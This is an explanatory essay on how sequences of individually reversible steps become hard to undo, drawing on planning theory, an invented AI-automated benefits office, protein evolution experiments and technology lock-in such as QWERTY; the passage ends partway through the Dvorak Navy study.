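# Cumulative irreversibility: how sequences of reversible steps become hard or impossible to undo

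## What is meant by cumulative irreversibility?

A sequence of actions is cumulatively irreversible when undoing it is impossible or would involve unacceptable expense, effort or harm, although each action was reversible when it was taken. This happens in technology markets, ecosystems, old software, legislation and territorial disputes, and researchers in these fields have mostly named it separately. Economists and political scientists write about path dependence, environmental scientists about thresholds and tipping points, and computer scientists about the reversibility of actions.

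In an invented example, the careful director of a public benefits office with forty caseworkers hands its casework to an AI system in twelve monthly steps. In January the system drafts letters to claimants and a caseworker signs them. In February it sorts incoming claims by urgency. Over the spring it starts checking documents and calculating payments. In June the office moves its case records into a new format that suits the system better, and in the autumn the tax authority and the housing department connect their computers to the system. The director requires that the office be able to reverse each step in the month it begins, and every step meets this condition. In January she would only have to tell the caseworkers to write their own letters again, and in June the old records are still on the old server.

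By December, thirty-four of the forty caseworkers have left, and the office has not replaced them because there was little for them to do. Every claim since June exists only in the new format. Two other agencies run daily processes on the system's output. Somebody can still turn the system off, but that will not restore the office to how it was the previous January.

### Undoing a step, and what it costs

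A *reversible step* is an action whose effects a stated party can undo through later actions, using a stated amount of time, money or other resources. The core of this definition comes from automated planning, the branch of computer science concerned with finding sequences of actions that reach a goal. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (Faber, Morak and Chrpa, 2021) calls an action reversible when other actions can return the world to its original state. If a[s] is the state that results from doing action a in state s, a reverse plan π is a list of further actions such that π[a[s]] = s whenever s is in a chosen set S and a is possible in s. An action with no such plan may lead to a dead end, a state from which the goal cannot be reached.

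Whether an action counts as reversible depends on the choice of S. Letting a machine draft an office's letters is reversible in every state where the office still employs people who can write them, and perhaps in no others. The condition π[a[s]] = s is also strict, since it requires a return to exactly the same state rather than a similar one.

Planning theory leaves open who does the undoing. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) specify this in *Can You Undo It?*, a classification of the tools that AI agents use. For exact restoration, they require that a full record of the earlier state exists, that an actor can already write that state back without help, and that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. The office can stop the drafting but cannot recall letters already sent, so by that standard even the January step cannot be undone once one claimant has opened a letter.

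The *residue* of an action is whatever remains changed after someone has undone it. Waghmare and Sufi found a harmless example in SQLite, a widely used database program. When they created a table with automatically numbered rows and then deleted it, an empty internal bookkeeping table remained. In the benefits office, the residue of January is a few hundred machine-worded letters that claimants still have, which are probably harmless too.

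*Compensation* is an action that makes up for an earlier one without restoring the exact earlier state. If the system wrongly cuts a payment in April and the office pays the arrears in May, the claimant has the money but still went a month with the rent unpaid. Whether this counts as reversal depends on what one wanted to restore. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, defines reversibility as the ability to maintain and restore a system's functional performance, which is a much looser standard than the planners' equation. Replacing the old caseworkers with forty newly trained ones who decide claims equally well would count as reversal under Verbruggen's definition, but not under that of Faber and colleagues. For institutions, the functional standard seems sensible, provided that somebody keeps track of what was not restored.

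*Reversal cost* is the money, time and effort needed to return from one state to an earlier one, and a *reversal budget* is the highest reversal cost that a decision-maker accepts. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) introduces costs because an action may be reversible in principle and still need a long, expensive or disruptive recovery. In its example, a software agent shops online, and every action costs one unit except returning a delivered item, which costs ten. The agent can undo adding an item to the cart for one unit. Undoing an order, so that the item is back in the cart and no order is placed, costs three units before the item ships, because the agent must cancel, search again and add the item again. After shipping, it costs twelve, because the agent must return the item instead of cancelling. An agent with a budget of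 five can therefore fill carts freely but should ask a human before it orders. The cost of twelve also assumes that the item is available when the agent tries to add it again. It may become unavailable any number of times before the agent succeeds, so no finite budget covers the worst case.

The director's budget might be one month's payroll. Reversing the January step in January takes her an afternoon, but reversing the whole year's steps in December means recruiting and training thirty-four people, converting half a year of records and persuading two agencies to rebuild their connections, which costs far more than her budget.

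### What later steps rest on

Much of that December bill comes from things that did not exist when the director made her early decisions. A *dependency* is something built on an earlier step that breaks if anyone undoes that step. The housing department's daily feed depends on the June record format, so restoring the old format would stop the feed. *Entrenchment* is the growth in the cost of undoing a step as more dependencies build up on it.

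*Path dependence* means that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events, not only on present conditions. In *Path Dependence, Its Critics and the Quest for 'Historical Economics'*, the economist Paul David relates it to a property of random processes called non-ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if the share of time it spends in each possible state, over a long enough run, doesn't depend on what happened early on. In a non-ergodic process, early events keep their influence. Suppose the same twelve steps had happened in a different order, with the tax authority connecting in February, before the change of format. It would have built its link to the old records, and the office might well have maintained those records all year for the tax authority to use.

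*Lock-in* is a state that persists because leaving it costs more than any party can or will pay. In December the director, the remaining staff and the claimants may all prefer the old arrangement but keep the new one because none of them has the budget to go back. In *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics*, Pierson (2000) writes that political courses of action, once introduced, can become "almost impossible to reverse", and that small or chance events may have large consequences. Path dependence and lock-in often occur together, and people use the words loosely, but path dependence concerns how a state arose and lock-in concerns why it lasts. For example, an office may have arrived at its filing system through a series of accidents and still be able to replace it over a weekend.

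A *ratchet* is a process that moves more easily in one direction than back. For example, a caseworker can leave at a month's notice, while training a successor takes most of a year. Reversal remains possible at every point but is slower, so a process that drifts a little each way will tend, over time, to end up further in the easier direction.

### Strict and practical irreversibility

Irreversibility is *strict* when there is no way to undo a change, and *practical* when there is a way but nobody can or will take it. If a claimant dies while waiting for money that the system wrongly refused, the loss is strictly irreversible because the office can do nothing for that person. The departure of thirty-four caseworkers is irreversible only in the practical sense, since people can learn the job again and a large enough grant would pay for it.

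The word "irreversible" is easy to define too broadly. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is irreversible in some sense because time runs one way. It is almost as easy to define the word too narrowly, by assuming unlimited money and patience. Environmental research has used the term vaguely for decades. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, screened the full text of 996 scientific articles and found 91 that used the terms substantively. Of these, 74.7% gave no explicit definition.

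Buhr and colleagues distinguish a categorical use of "irreversible", meaning final, from a relative use, which depends on a scale of time or space. The current glossary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which they reproduce, uses the relative sense. Under its definition, a disturbed state is irreversible on a given time scale if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the time scale of interest. A change that would reverse naturally in five thousand years is then irreversible for a government that plans in decades, though a geologist might reasonably call it temporary. They also cite the climate scientist Tim Lenton, who warned in 2014 that a change can be reversible in principle but not in practice.

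Verbruggen places changes on a scale from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute end. A change's position depends on how long its effects last, how much it costs to revoke them and whether anything can substitute for what is gone. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, counts a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier state or if what people can do is not enough.

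In most familiar cases of cumulative irreversibility, in markets, software, law and politics, reversal is possible in principle but does not happen in practice. Either someone could pay to leave the arrangement and does not, or the party that wants to leave lacks the money. Disclosed information comes closest to being an exception, because people who have read it cannot be paid to forget it.

Practical irreversibility can also end without any change in the thing itself. If a scandal persuades a minister to fund forty trainees, the benefits office becomes reversible, although its records, staff and connections are the same as before. A budget cut can have the opposite effect. A claim of irreversibility is therefore incomplete unless it specifies for whom, by when and at what price. Buhr and colleagues note that the classification may affect how willing societies are to bear the cost of intervening.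 If so, calling an expensive reversal impossible could help prevent it by making people less willing to fund it.

### One-way and two-way doors

A common rule of management is to make reversible decisions quickly and irreversible ones slowly. Its best-known form comes from Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. In his letter to shareholders for 2015, he called consequential decisions that are irreversible or nearly so one-way doors, or Type 1 decisions, and said people should make them methodically and after much consultation. He wrote that most decisions are two-way doors, or Type 2. Anyone who dislikes the result can "reopen the door and go back through", so individuals or small groups with good judgment should make these decisions quickly.

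Bezos worried mainly that large organisations tend to use the heavy process meant for one-way doors on two-way doors too, which makes them slow, timid and less inventive. He discussed the opposite mistake in a footnote, where he supposed that companies which habitually rush through one-way doors die before they get large. He conceded that there was "undoubtedly some survivorship bias" in this.

The reasoning works well for a single decision. Let p be the chance that a decision is wrong, h the harm it does before anyone notices, r the loss from reversing it and d the loss from waiting long enough to be sure. Acting now is the better choice roughly when p × (h + r) is smaller than d. When h and r are small, acting now can be better even if the decision is quite likely to be wrong. Bezos made much the same argument in Amazon's letter for 2016, *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*, saying that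 most decisions need only about 70% of the information one would like to have, and that for people who correct course well, being wrong may do less damage than being slow. When r is very large, waiting is more likely to be better. Sunstein's account of irreparable loss explains this through what economists call option value, the idea that it can be worth paying a premium to keep a choice open while new information comes in.

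The evidence for the rule is the experience of executives at one very successful company, and its wording has changed as others repeated it. In Amazon's letter for 2024, Andy Jassy, who succeeded Bezos as chief executive, described a two-way door as one that people can walk back through with "few (if any) ramifications", and said that the vast majority of decisions are like this. Gupta (2017), presenting the rule as career advice in *Fortune*, used the heading "Any decision can be undone", which Bezos had not claimed.

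Bezos sorts decisions one at a time, by what it would take to undo each of them now. One of Amazon's own decisions is hard to sort this way. In the letter for 2016, he recalls that inviting outside sellers to compete with Amazon on its own product pages "set up hundreds of smaller decisions". By 2015, according to the letter for that year, outside sellers accounted for close to half of the units sold on the site, and more than 70,000 of them each sold over $100,000 worth of goods a year. Withdrawing the invitation would have been much harder by then than in its first month.

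The director of the benefits office could have followed the rule to the letter. Each month she asked whether she could reverse that month's step, and each month she could, so she had good reason to move quickly. But following the rule does not establish whether she could still return to where she started after twelve reversible steps.

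## Why does the reversibility of each step not carry over to the sequence?

The director's monthly check has a good argument behind it. Suppose her steps take the office from state s₀ to s₁, then to s₂, and so on up to sₙ, and that for every step i some action bᵢ takes the office from sᵢ back to sᵢ₋₁. She can then undo the steps in reverse order. From sₙ, bₙ takes the office to sₙ₋₁, which is exactly the state in which bₙ₋₁ works, and after n such actions the office is back at s₀. If undoing step i takes effort cᵢ, the whole return takes at most c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ. It can take less if there is a shortcut. For example, someone who has made fifty edits to a document can undo them all by closing it without saving.

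Given its assumptions, the argument is sound however the steps affect one another, because the director undoes step i only after removing everything that came after it. In a text editor with an unlimited undo history, checking that each step can be undone does guarantee that the whole sequence can be.

But the argument assumes that nothing changes except through the director's own steps, that each bᵢ restores the earlier state exactly and never fails, and that each bᵢ stays available on its original terms. It also leaves open whether she would accept the total burden of reversing every step. Real sequences break these conditions. Some failures need only a large number of steps, while others need steps that affect one another. One way to tell them apart is to imagine that twenty people in twenty towns each took one of the steps and never met. If returning all twenty to their starting points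 is still harder than expected from the separate checks, the difficulty comes from the number of steps alone.

### Failures that come from adding up

A landlord allows his tenant any alteration that costs no more than £5 to put right. Over two years she puts up twenty hooks, each of which costs £4 to remove and fill. She has kept to the rule, but the bill when she leaves is £80. This is consistent with the argument from inverses, which shows only that undoing the sequence costs no more than the sum of undoing each step. It is a mistake to infer that a sequence is within budget because each step is. If each step can cost up to B to undo, n steps can cost up to n × B, so the rule doesn't limit the total unless somebody also limits n. The same arithmetic applies to a formal reversal budget of the kind that Canonaco and colleagues define, if an agent's designers apply it to each action separately.

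If the steps are independent, the chance of undoing all of them is the product of the chances of undoing each one, so a long sequence can be hard to reverse even when each step is easy to reverse. Suppose a librarian lends a hundred books to a hundred readers, each with a 0.99 chance of returning the book. If the readers act independently, the chance that all hundred books come back is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The chance of a full return drops below one half at the sixty-ninth loan. For a 95% chance of getting every book back, each reader's chance of losing a book would have to be about 1 in 1,950.

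The chance of recovering every book depends heavily on whether the losses are independent. If all hundred books travel in one van that has a 1% chance of catching fire, each book still has a 0.99 chance of coming back, and so does the whole collection. If exactly one of the hundred readers is a thief and nobody knows which, each loan again has a 0.99 chance of ending well, but the chance of recovering every book is zero. A 0.99 chance of reversing each step is therefore compatible with any chance from 0 to 0.99 of reversing the whole sequence.

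Opportunities to undo a step can also expire. Suppose a couple furnishing a house buy one piece of furniture a week from a shop that accepts returns for thirty days. They can return each piece when they buy it, but by the day they buy the twentieth, they can return only that one and the four before it. If they had bought everything on one day, they could have returned all of it for a month. Going slowly, which is normally the cautious approach, makes this problem worse.

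Sometimes a step becomes hard or impossible to undo without any announced deadline, because other people act in the meantime. A man who is giving up his car hands back his parking space, knowing that his landlord would return it that afternoon if he asked. If there is a 2% chance each week that the landlord lets it to somebody else, there is about a 65% chance that it will be gone within a year. The original argument assumes a closed world, in which no outsider can act. A longer sequence gives outsiders more time and more opportunities to interfere, even when the steps are unrelated.

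In the last failure of this kind, each undone step leaves a small residue. The tenant fills her holes neatly, but the new paint is a shade lighter than the old. One patch is invisible from the middle of the room, but twenty make the wall look speckled, and the landlord has to repaint it. If each undone step leaves a discrepancy of size ε, and the discrepancies add up, then n undone steps leave a total of up to n × ε. Whether this matters depends on the effect of the total. Some lakes can absorb pollution with little visible effect until it reaches a threshold, and personal details that reveal almost nothing one at a time can together identify someone.

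### Failures that need steps to affect one another

The twenty people in twenty towns would not run into the remaining problems. A simple measure of how later steps affect step i is the difficulty of undoing it alone at the end of the sequence, with all the other steps left in place, minus the difficulty of undoing it immediately after it happened. For the tenant's first hook, the difference is zero. A positive difference means that later steps have entrenched the earlier one.

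An electrician runs a cable along a kitchen wall, a plasterer covers it, a tiler tiles over the plaster, and so on through twenty stages of work. Suppose each stage costs 4 to strip out and 4 to redo. On the first day, removing the cable costs 4. If the owner regrets the cable's position after the last stage, she has to strip out all twenty stages and redo nineteen of them, which costs 80 + 76 = 156. The argument from inverses still holds, since she can get back to a bare wall for 80. But people more often regret one decision than all of them, and the argument implies nothing about undoing one decision while keeping the rest.

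Having to undo steps in a fixed order also reduces the number that can be expected to be undone. Suppose again that there are a hundred steps and that each attempt to undo one works with probability 0.99, independently of the others. If a failure at any step blocks access to every step beneath it, the expected number of steps undone is about 63, compared with 99 without the blocking.

Steps can also use up the means of undoing them. A novelist's word processor keeps one backup copy, which it replaces with the current text before each edit. She can undo any edit immediately after making it, but the backup for the second edit overwrites the only copy of the original text. Similarly, if the tenant has set aside £5 for mistakes, she can pay to remove any one of her hooks, but not two. In the benefits office, the caseworkers who left in the autumn could have trained replacements for those who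 left in the spring.

Residues become more serious when steps interact. The original argument holds only if bᵢ starts from exactly sᵢ, but after an imperfect undoing of the next step, it starts from a nearby state. If twenty undoings each add one unit of error and leave earlier errors unchanged, the total error is 20 units. If each undoing also enlarges the existing error by a tenth, the total is about 57.

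These two groups of failures call for different remedies. People can catch most problems in the first group by tracking the total effort and expense of undoing the steps so far, the combined chance of failure, and the deadlines for reversing each step. Adding up the original estimates will not catch entrenchment, because entrenchment makes steps harder to undo than they were when the estimates were made.

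Later steps can make an earlier step impossible to undo on its own. Gong, Suchard and Bloom (2013), in *Stability-mediated epistasis constrains the evolution of an influenza protein*, recall an example from the biologist John Maynard Smith. He compared protein evolution to a game in which players turn one word into another by changing one letter at a time, and every intermediate has to be a word, as in WORD, WORE, GORE, GONE, GENE. A player can undo each of these moves immediately after making it. At GENE, however, undoing only the first move gives GEND, undoing only the second gives WENE, and undoing only the third gives GERE, none of which is an ordinary English word. The player can now undo only the last move directly, but can still return to WORD through GONE, GORE and WORE.

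### A hormone receptor that could not go back

Maynard Smith's comparison is apt because natural selection works rather like a step-by-step check. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a mutation can exchange one amino acid for another. If the changed protein works badly, selection tends to remove it. If it works as well as before or better, the change may spread through the whole population, where it is called a substitution. Selection depends on how the protein works now, not on what the change will make possible or impossible later. The effect of one mutation can depend on which others are present, an interaction biologists call *epistasis*. When Gong and colleagues put the 39 mutations from one stretch of an influenza protein's history singly into the ancestral protein, several did harm. They had been harmless when they originally spread, after or alongside other mutations that made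 the protein more stable.

That experiment concerned forward evolution, whereas *An epistatic ratchet constrains the direction of glucocorticoid receptor evolution* (Bridgham, Ortlund and Thornton, 2009) tested whether evolution could be reversed. The glucocorticoid receptor is a protein that switches genes on when it binds the stress hormone cortisol. Its ancestor in the last common ancestor of cartilaginous and bony fish responded to the hormones aldosterone and deoxycorticosterone, and more weakly to cortisol. Forty million years later, that receptor's descendant responded to cortisol alone, and 37 of its amino acids had changed. Bridgham and colleagues inferred the sequences of both receptors statistically from 60 related proteins, had the genes synthesised, and put them into hamster cells with a gene for luciferase, an enzyme that produces light. The more strongly a hormone activated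 the receptor, the more light the cells gave off.

Earlier work by the same group had traced the change in function to seven of the 37 substitutions. Two of these had large effects and moved a segment of the protein called helix 7, and the other five completed the switch. When the researchers introduced all seven into the older receptor, it became specific to cortisol. To reverse the change, they restored the original amino acids at those seven positions in the younger receptor, but the resulting protein responded to no hormone, even at very high doses. The protein also failed to respond when they restored only the two with large effects, or every other combination that included those two.

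The cause had to lie among the other thirty substitutions. Bridgham and colleagues found six positions where living receptors that still have the old function have also kept the old amino acid. Their X-ray crystal structure of the younger receptor showed that five of the six lay on helix 7 or touched it. The later substitutions at these five positions fitted the receptor's new shape. In the old shape, some would have collided with neighbouring parts, and others no longer supported helix 7 in its old position. When the researchers reversed these five substitutions along with the original seven, the receptor again responded to all three hormones and again preferred aldosterone. However, half-maximal activation still took about eleven times as much aldosterone as in the ancestor. They attribute this shortfall to some of the remaining 25 substitutions.

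This is a case of entrenchment because of when the five substitutions occurred. In the older receptor, before the switch, they raised the amount of aldosterone needed for half-maximal activation seventyfold and abolished the response to cortisol, so selection would probably have removed them. When they were added after all seven switching substitutions, they cut the amount of cortisol needed to about an eleventh. They were therefore improvements, or at least harmless, once the function had changed, but they also made the old function unreachable by the direct route.

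There was still a way back in principle. One measured sequence of working receptors reverses three of the smaller switching substitutions first, then the five later ones, and finally the two with large effects. But the first steps on this route do not improve the response to the old hormones. Even if an animal's survival had come to depend on that response, selection would not have favoured these steps, and each would have had to spread by chance. Bridgham and colleagues put the probability of all of them in combination at "virtually zero". The researchers, who could see the whole route, changed the twelve amino acids in a laboratory, so the change was irreversible in practice only for a process that accepts or rejects one step at a time.

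Bridgham and colleagues acknowledged limits to their experiment. It tested only direct reversal, and an unknown number of other mutations might compensate for the five that block it. Such mutations would have to relieve the collisions in the old shape and also improve the old function while the protein was still in the new shape, and few mutations are likely to do both. The experiment also covered only one protein. The researchers expected the same pattern wherever a change in function depends on interacting parts. They expected changes that come from a single mutation, or from several whose effects simply add, to be easy to reverse.

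### How often later steps entrench earlier ones

A receptor that changed function might be a special case. Shah, McCandlish and Plotkin (2014), in *Historical Contingency and Entrenchment in Protein Evolution Under Purifying Selection*, simulated a protein whose function stayed the same. They started from a bacterial transport protein of 238 amino acids and ran a hundred simulated histories of fifty substitutions each. They estimated each mutant's stability with a computer model and treated mutants as less fit the further their stability departed from the original protein's. Almost every substitution was nearly neutral when it spread, and after fifty substitutions fitness had fallen by only about 0.05% on average.

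For each substitution, Shah and colleagues then calculated how much more harm it would do to reverse it later than to reverse it immediately. This is the measure of entrenchment used above for kitchens and hooks, with lost fitness in place of money. In the preprint, entrenchment was positive for about 81% of pairs of earlier and later substitutions, and averaged about 18 on a scale where effects smaller than one are hardly affected by selection. When the model was changed so that extra stability did no harm, entrenchment was still positive for about 71% of pairs. It tended to grow with each further substitution for only 60% of substitutions, which Shah and colleagues call a modest tendency.

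They also ran simulations in which the protein started some way from the best level of stability, so that selection favoured change. These gave the opposite result, with beneficial substitutions becoming easier to reverse as more of them accumulated. Their combined benefit was smaller than the sum of their separate benefits, so losing one did less harm when others were present.

Later steps seem to entrench an earlier one when they rely on it and make it easier to undo when they duplicate its effect. This may explain why the simulation and the receptor differ. In the simulation, the beneficial substitutions all improved the same stability score, so each could partly stand in for another. In the receptor, the later substitutions that entrenched the new function worked well only because helix 7 had already moved. Outside biology, too, adding steps does not always make earlier ones harder to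 undo. An office that has opened three separate channels for complaints can close the first more easily than when it was the only one.

Genome data show a similar division, though perhaps for another reason. *Senescence and entrenchment in evolution of amino acid sites* compares vertebrate and insect genomes and reports strong entrenchment at sites where selection mainly removes changes. At sites where selection has favoured change, the current amino acid tends to become less fit over time. The paper attributes this decline to a changing environment, whereas Shah and colleagues attribute their result to diminishing returns.

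Simulations depend on their stand-in for fitness, so experiments on living cells provide stronger evidence here. Starr, Flynn and colleagues (2018), in *Pervasive contingency and entrenchment in a billion years of Hsp90 evolution*, studied Hsp90, a protein that helps other proteins fold and that yeast need to live. They reconstructed its history from an ancestor about a billion years old and found 98 ancestral amino acids that modern yeast has since replaced. They restored each one separately in the modern protein and let the resulting yeast strains compete. By their preferred estimate, 93% of the reversals were harmful, although three other statistical methods gave figures between 54% and 95%. The typical harm was small, a disadvantage of about 1% per generation, even though the researchers had engineered the cells to make only about a hundredth of the usual amount of Hsp90 so that small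 effects would show up.

Starr and colleagues then restored whole sets of ancestral amino acids at once. An ancestor about 450 million years old differs from modern yeast at 42 places in the part of the protein they studied. If the harm from each restoration had simply accumulated, a yeast cell with all 42 restored would have had a fitness of 0.65, compared with 1 for modern yeast. Its measured fitness was 0.99. For the billion-year-old ancestor, with 60 differences, the expected fitness was 0.23 and the measured fitness was 0.43, which rose to 0.96 when one further amino acid was restored elsewhere in the protein. The old amino acids worked well together and were harmful only in combination with the new ones. Checks on single steps can therefore make a return look either easier or harder than it is. Someone who tested the 42 reversals one at a time would conclude that a full return would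 greatly reduce fitness, when making them all at once would barely reduce it.

The newest work disputes how common entrenchment is. Some earlier simulations, using statistical models fitted to thousands of related protein sequences, had found entrenchment even when evolution was supposed to be neutral, with chance, not advantage, deciding which changes spread. In *Epistasis plays a limited role in driving entrenchment during neutral protein evolution*, Schmelkin, Chung and colleagues (2026) objected that those sequences come from proteins with quite different jobs, so the simulations allowed changes that no protein with one fixed job would survive. They collected 78 sets of sequences, each covering one protein in up to a hundred vertebrate species, and measured how far the model's score varied within each set. They then reran the simulation and rejected any change that took the score outside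 that range. Under this restriction, about 98% of single reversals kept the score within the range.

Schmelkin and colleagues conclude that strong entrenchment suggests a history that was not neutral and was possibly adaptive. Shah and colleagues found nearly the opposite, but the two teams used different proxies for fitness, so neither result settles the matter. The disagreement may also be partly about what counts as harm. The harm from reversal can increase for most steps and still be small for nearly all of them. For example, a reversal that puts yeast at a 1% disadvantage is harmful in a sensitive competition experiment, but the corresponding change might still fall within the range of scores seen among healthy vertebrates.

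Two further studies support a middle position. *Mapping mutational effects along the evolutionary landscape of HIV envelope* compares two strains of the virus and reports that some of the substitutions separating them are entrenched, while many others could be swapped without harm. *Origins and breadth of pairwise epistasis in an α-helix of β-lactamase TEM-1*, on a bacterial enzyme that breaks down antibiotics, reports that interactions between mutations are widespread, but that the mutations' effects are fairly consistent and do not change quickly as the rest of the protein changes.

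### Routes that close and routes that open

The most complete measurements show that interactions between mutations can open routes as well as close them, so a sequence of changes need not end with fewer options than it started with. Park, Metzger and Thornton (2022), in *Epistatic drift causes gradual decay of predictability in protein evolution*, studied the part of the steroid hormone receptors that binds DNA. They made nine versions, seven of them reconstructed ancestors, covering 700 million years of evolution, and tested every possible single amino acid change in each. Sixty percent of the mutations had significantly different effects in different versions, and 22% were beneficial in some and harmful in others. The effects of about 54% changed very little over the whole period, partly because many mutations wreck the protein in every version. Only 5% were both tolerable and constant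 in their effect.

The effects that did change mostly drifted, a little at a time and in no particular direction. On average, each substitution altered the effects of about 60 other possible mutations. Park and colleagues found that among the mutations whose effects changed fastest, 90% of those that were acceptable in the ancestor of the steroid receptors became unacceptable in at least one descendant, and 55% of those that were unacceptable in the ancestor later became acceptable. The glucocorticoid receptor, where five clearly identifiable mutations blocked reversal, therefore seems to be unusual. More often, a route closes because of many small changes, none of which stands out as the decisive step.

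Metzger, Park and colleagues, in *Epistasis facilitates functional evolution in an ancient transcription factor*, make the stronger claim that interactions help proteins acquire new functions. They used measurements of all 160,000 combinations of amino acids at four positions in one ancestral receptor, which recorded whether each combination could activate genes through either of two DNA sequences. They then fitted statistical models with and without interactions between positions. The model with interactions had 1,603 working combinations, and the model without them had 1,080. Of the 1,603, 99.8% belonged to a single network that evolution could cross one small mutation at a time without passing through a protein that failed. Leaving out the interactions removed more than 80% of the single mutations that switch the receptor from one DNA sequence to the other. In simulated evolution without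 selection for the new function, the switch took about 25% fewer steps on average when the interactions were present.

These results concern four positions in one protein, and the comparison is with a statistical model that leaves out interactions, because no protein without them is available to test. Metzger and colleagues also accept that interactions block some of the paths between any two particular sequences. Those paths matter for reversibility, because reversing a change means returning to one particular sequence. New paths to other sequences help only if one of those sequences would do as well.

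A protein that regains its old function through a new structure has reversed by Verbruggen's functional standard. But Bridgham and colleagues do not count this as reversal, because the protein has gone forward to a state that only resembles the old one.

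## How do individual choices lock a market into one technology?

In a market, a different person takes each step. Someone who buys a video recorder can sell it next week, and someone who learns one keyboard can learn another, but neither can undo what everyone else has bought or learned. The director of the benefits office could have decided to reverse her own twelve steps, but no buyer has that power over a market. A technology may therefore stay in use even when many of its users would prefer another. Economists have argued for some forty years over how often this happens and whether it does any harm.

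### Why popularity can feed on itself

A technology has *increasing returns* to adoption when each new user makes it a better choice for the next one. Some technologies instead become worse choices as more people adopt them. The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, gives the example of hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as builders run out of good dam sites. Increasing returns can come from experience, as when engineers improve an aircraft after seeing how it flies. They can also come from a *network effect*, in which a product becomes more valuable to each user as others use it. A fax machine, for example, is useless if nobody else has one.

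*Switching costs* are the equipment, retraining and lost time needed to change from one technology to another. On their own they hold users only for a while. In a survey of path dependence, the economic historian Puffert calls this temporary hold the most trivial form of path dependence, because old equipment wears out and the owner can then buy something different. But over half of the world's railway routes keep a gauge (the distance between the rails) from the early nineteenth century, even though none of the track or rolling stock from that period is still in use. A railway almost never replaces all its track and wheels at once, so each new part has to fit the old parts around it. The line also has to match the gauge of neighbouring lines if trains are to run through.

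### A market decided by order of arrival

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed how chance can decide which technology wins. In its basic model, people who need to replace an old machine arrive one at a time. Each must choose technology A or B on arrival and keep it. They know what both are worth at that moment, and later adoptions do not change what they get.

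Suppose people arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, A and B. Type R initially values A at 10 and B at 8, while type S values A at 8 and B at 10. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.2 to its value for both types. Each arrival is equally likely to be either type, and anyone who values the two technologies equally follows their original preference. An S-type initially values B at 2 more than A. A lead of 10 adopters for A makes up that difference, so an S-type chooses A only once it is at least 11 ahead. From then on, everyone who arrives chooses A. By the same reasoning, B wins if it gets 11 ahead.

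Until then, the lead goes up by one when an R-type arrives and down by one when an S-type arrives, like a running count of heads minus tails. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* describes this as a random walk between two absorbing barriers, values the process cannot leave once it reaches them. With barriers at 11 in each direction, the walk takes an average of 11 × 11 = 121 adopters to reach one. A weaker network effect delays lock-in. In the version Puffert tabulates, each adopter adds only 0.1, so the necessary lead is 21 and the average wait is 441 adopters.

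No single adopter decides which technology wins. When A leads by x, its chance of winning is (x + 11)/22, so each arrival before lock-in changes that chance by 1/22, or about 4.5 percentage points. The adopter who extends A's lead from 10 to 11 makes its victory certain, but A was already about 95% likely to win.

The subsidy needed to turn the next S-type back to B measures how entrenched the market has become. At a lead of 11, an S-type gets only 0.2 more from A than from B, so a subsidy of 0.2 is enough. At a lead of 111, the subsidy has to be 20.2, although nobody's tastes have changed. A government would also have to turn 101 arrivals in a row to bring the lead back to 10. If half of them were R-types, who need larger subsidies, the bill would be about 1,232. Even with the lead back at 10, A would still have a 95% chance of winning again. Arthur concludes that small subsidies cannot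 reopen a locked market, while a large enough one can move it to the other technology.

This result requires increasing returns. Arthur shows that if extra adopters add nothing to a technology's value, or reduce it, the two technologies each end up with half the market, regardless of the order in which early adopters arrive.

In this model, lock-in can benefit even people who originally preferred the losing technology. Suppose A locks in when it has 66 adopters and B has 55. If the thousandth adopter is an S-type, they get about 197 from A, compared with about 110 from B had the market stayed evenly split. Nobody could have predicted the outcome, and it persists, but a win for B would have been equally good overall.

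### The QWERTY keyboard

The usual example of a market locking into a worse technology is the QWERTY keyboard, described by David (1985) in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. In 1867 Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied to patent a writing machine whose typebars, the metal arms carrying the letters, jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession. By David's account, Sholes spent six years rearranging an alphabetical keyboard to reduce the jams. In 1873 the arms maker Remington took over the design and brought the layout close to the modern one. Smithsonian Magazine's *Fact of Fiction* reports on researchers who doubt even this part of the story and trace the layout to suggestions from telegraph operators.

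QWERTY's early lead was small. At the start of the 1880s, Americans can't have had many more than 5,000 machines with the layout, and competitors were selling typewriters that could not jam because they had no typebars. Some of these had the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and instructors taught it first on Remington's QWERTY layout. Offices bought the machines that trained typists could use, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option.

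David attributes the outcome to three conditions. The first is technical interrelatedness, meaning that machines and typists' skills had to match. The second is a form of increasing returns, in which the whole system of offices, typists and schools became cheaper to use as more people joined it. The third is that investment in skill was "quasi-irreversible", because retraining a typist on another layout was expensive. But manufacturers could rearrange their keys at little cost, so it paid them to fit their machines to the typists. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, since a typist could take the new skill to another firm.

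David concluded that competition had driven the industry too early into "standardization on the wrong system". As evidence that it was the wrong one, he cited a rival layout that August Dvorak had patented in the 1930s. According to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s had shown that retraining typists on Dvorak's layout would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work.

Liebowitz and Margolis re-examined that evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) and found QWERTY about as good as any alternative. They described the Navy study in *Typing Errors*, a 1996 article in *Reason*. After several libraries failed to find a copy of the study, Liebowitz and Margolis got one from a group called Dvorak International. The Navy had retrained 14 typists on Dvorak keyboards for 83 hours, and their average speed rose from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%. It retrained a second group of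 18 on QWERTY, who started at 29 words a minute and gained 28%.

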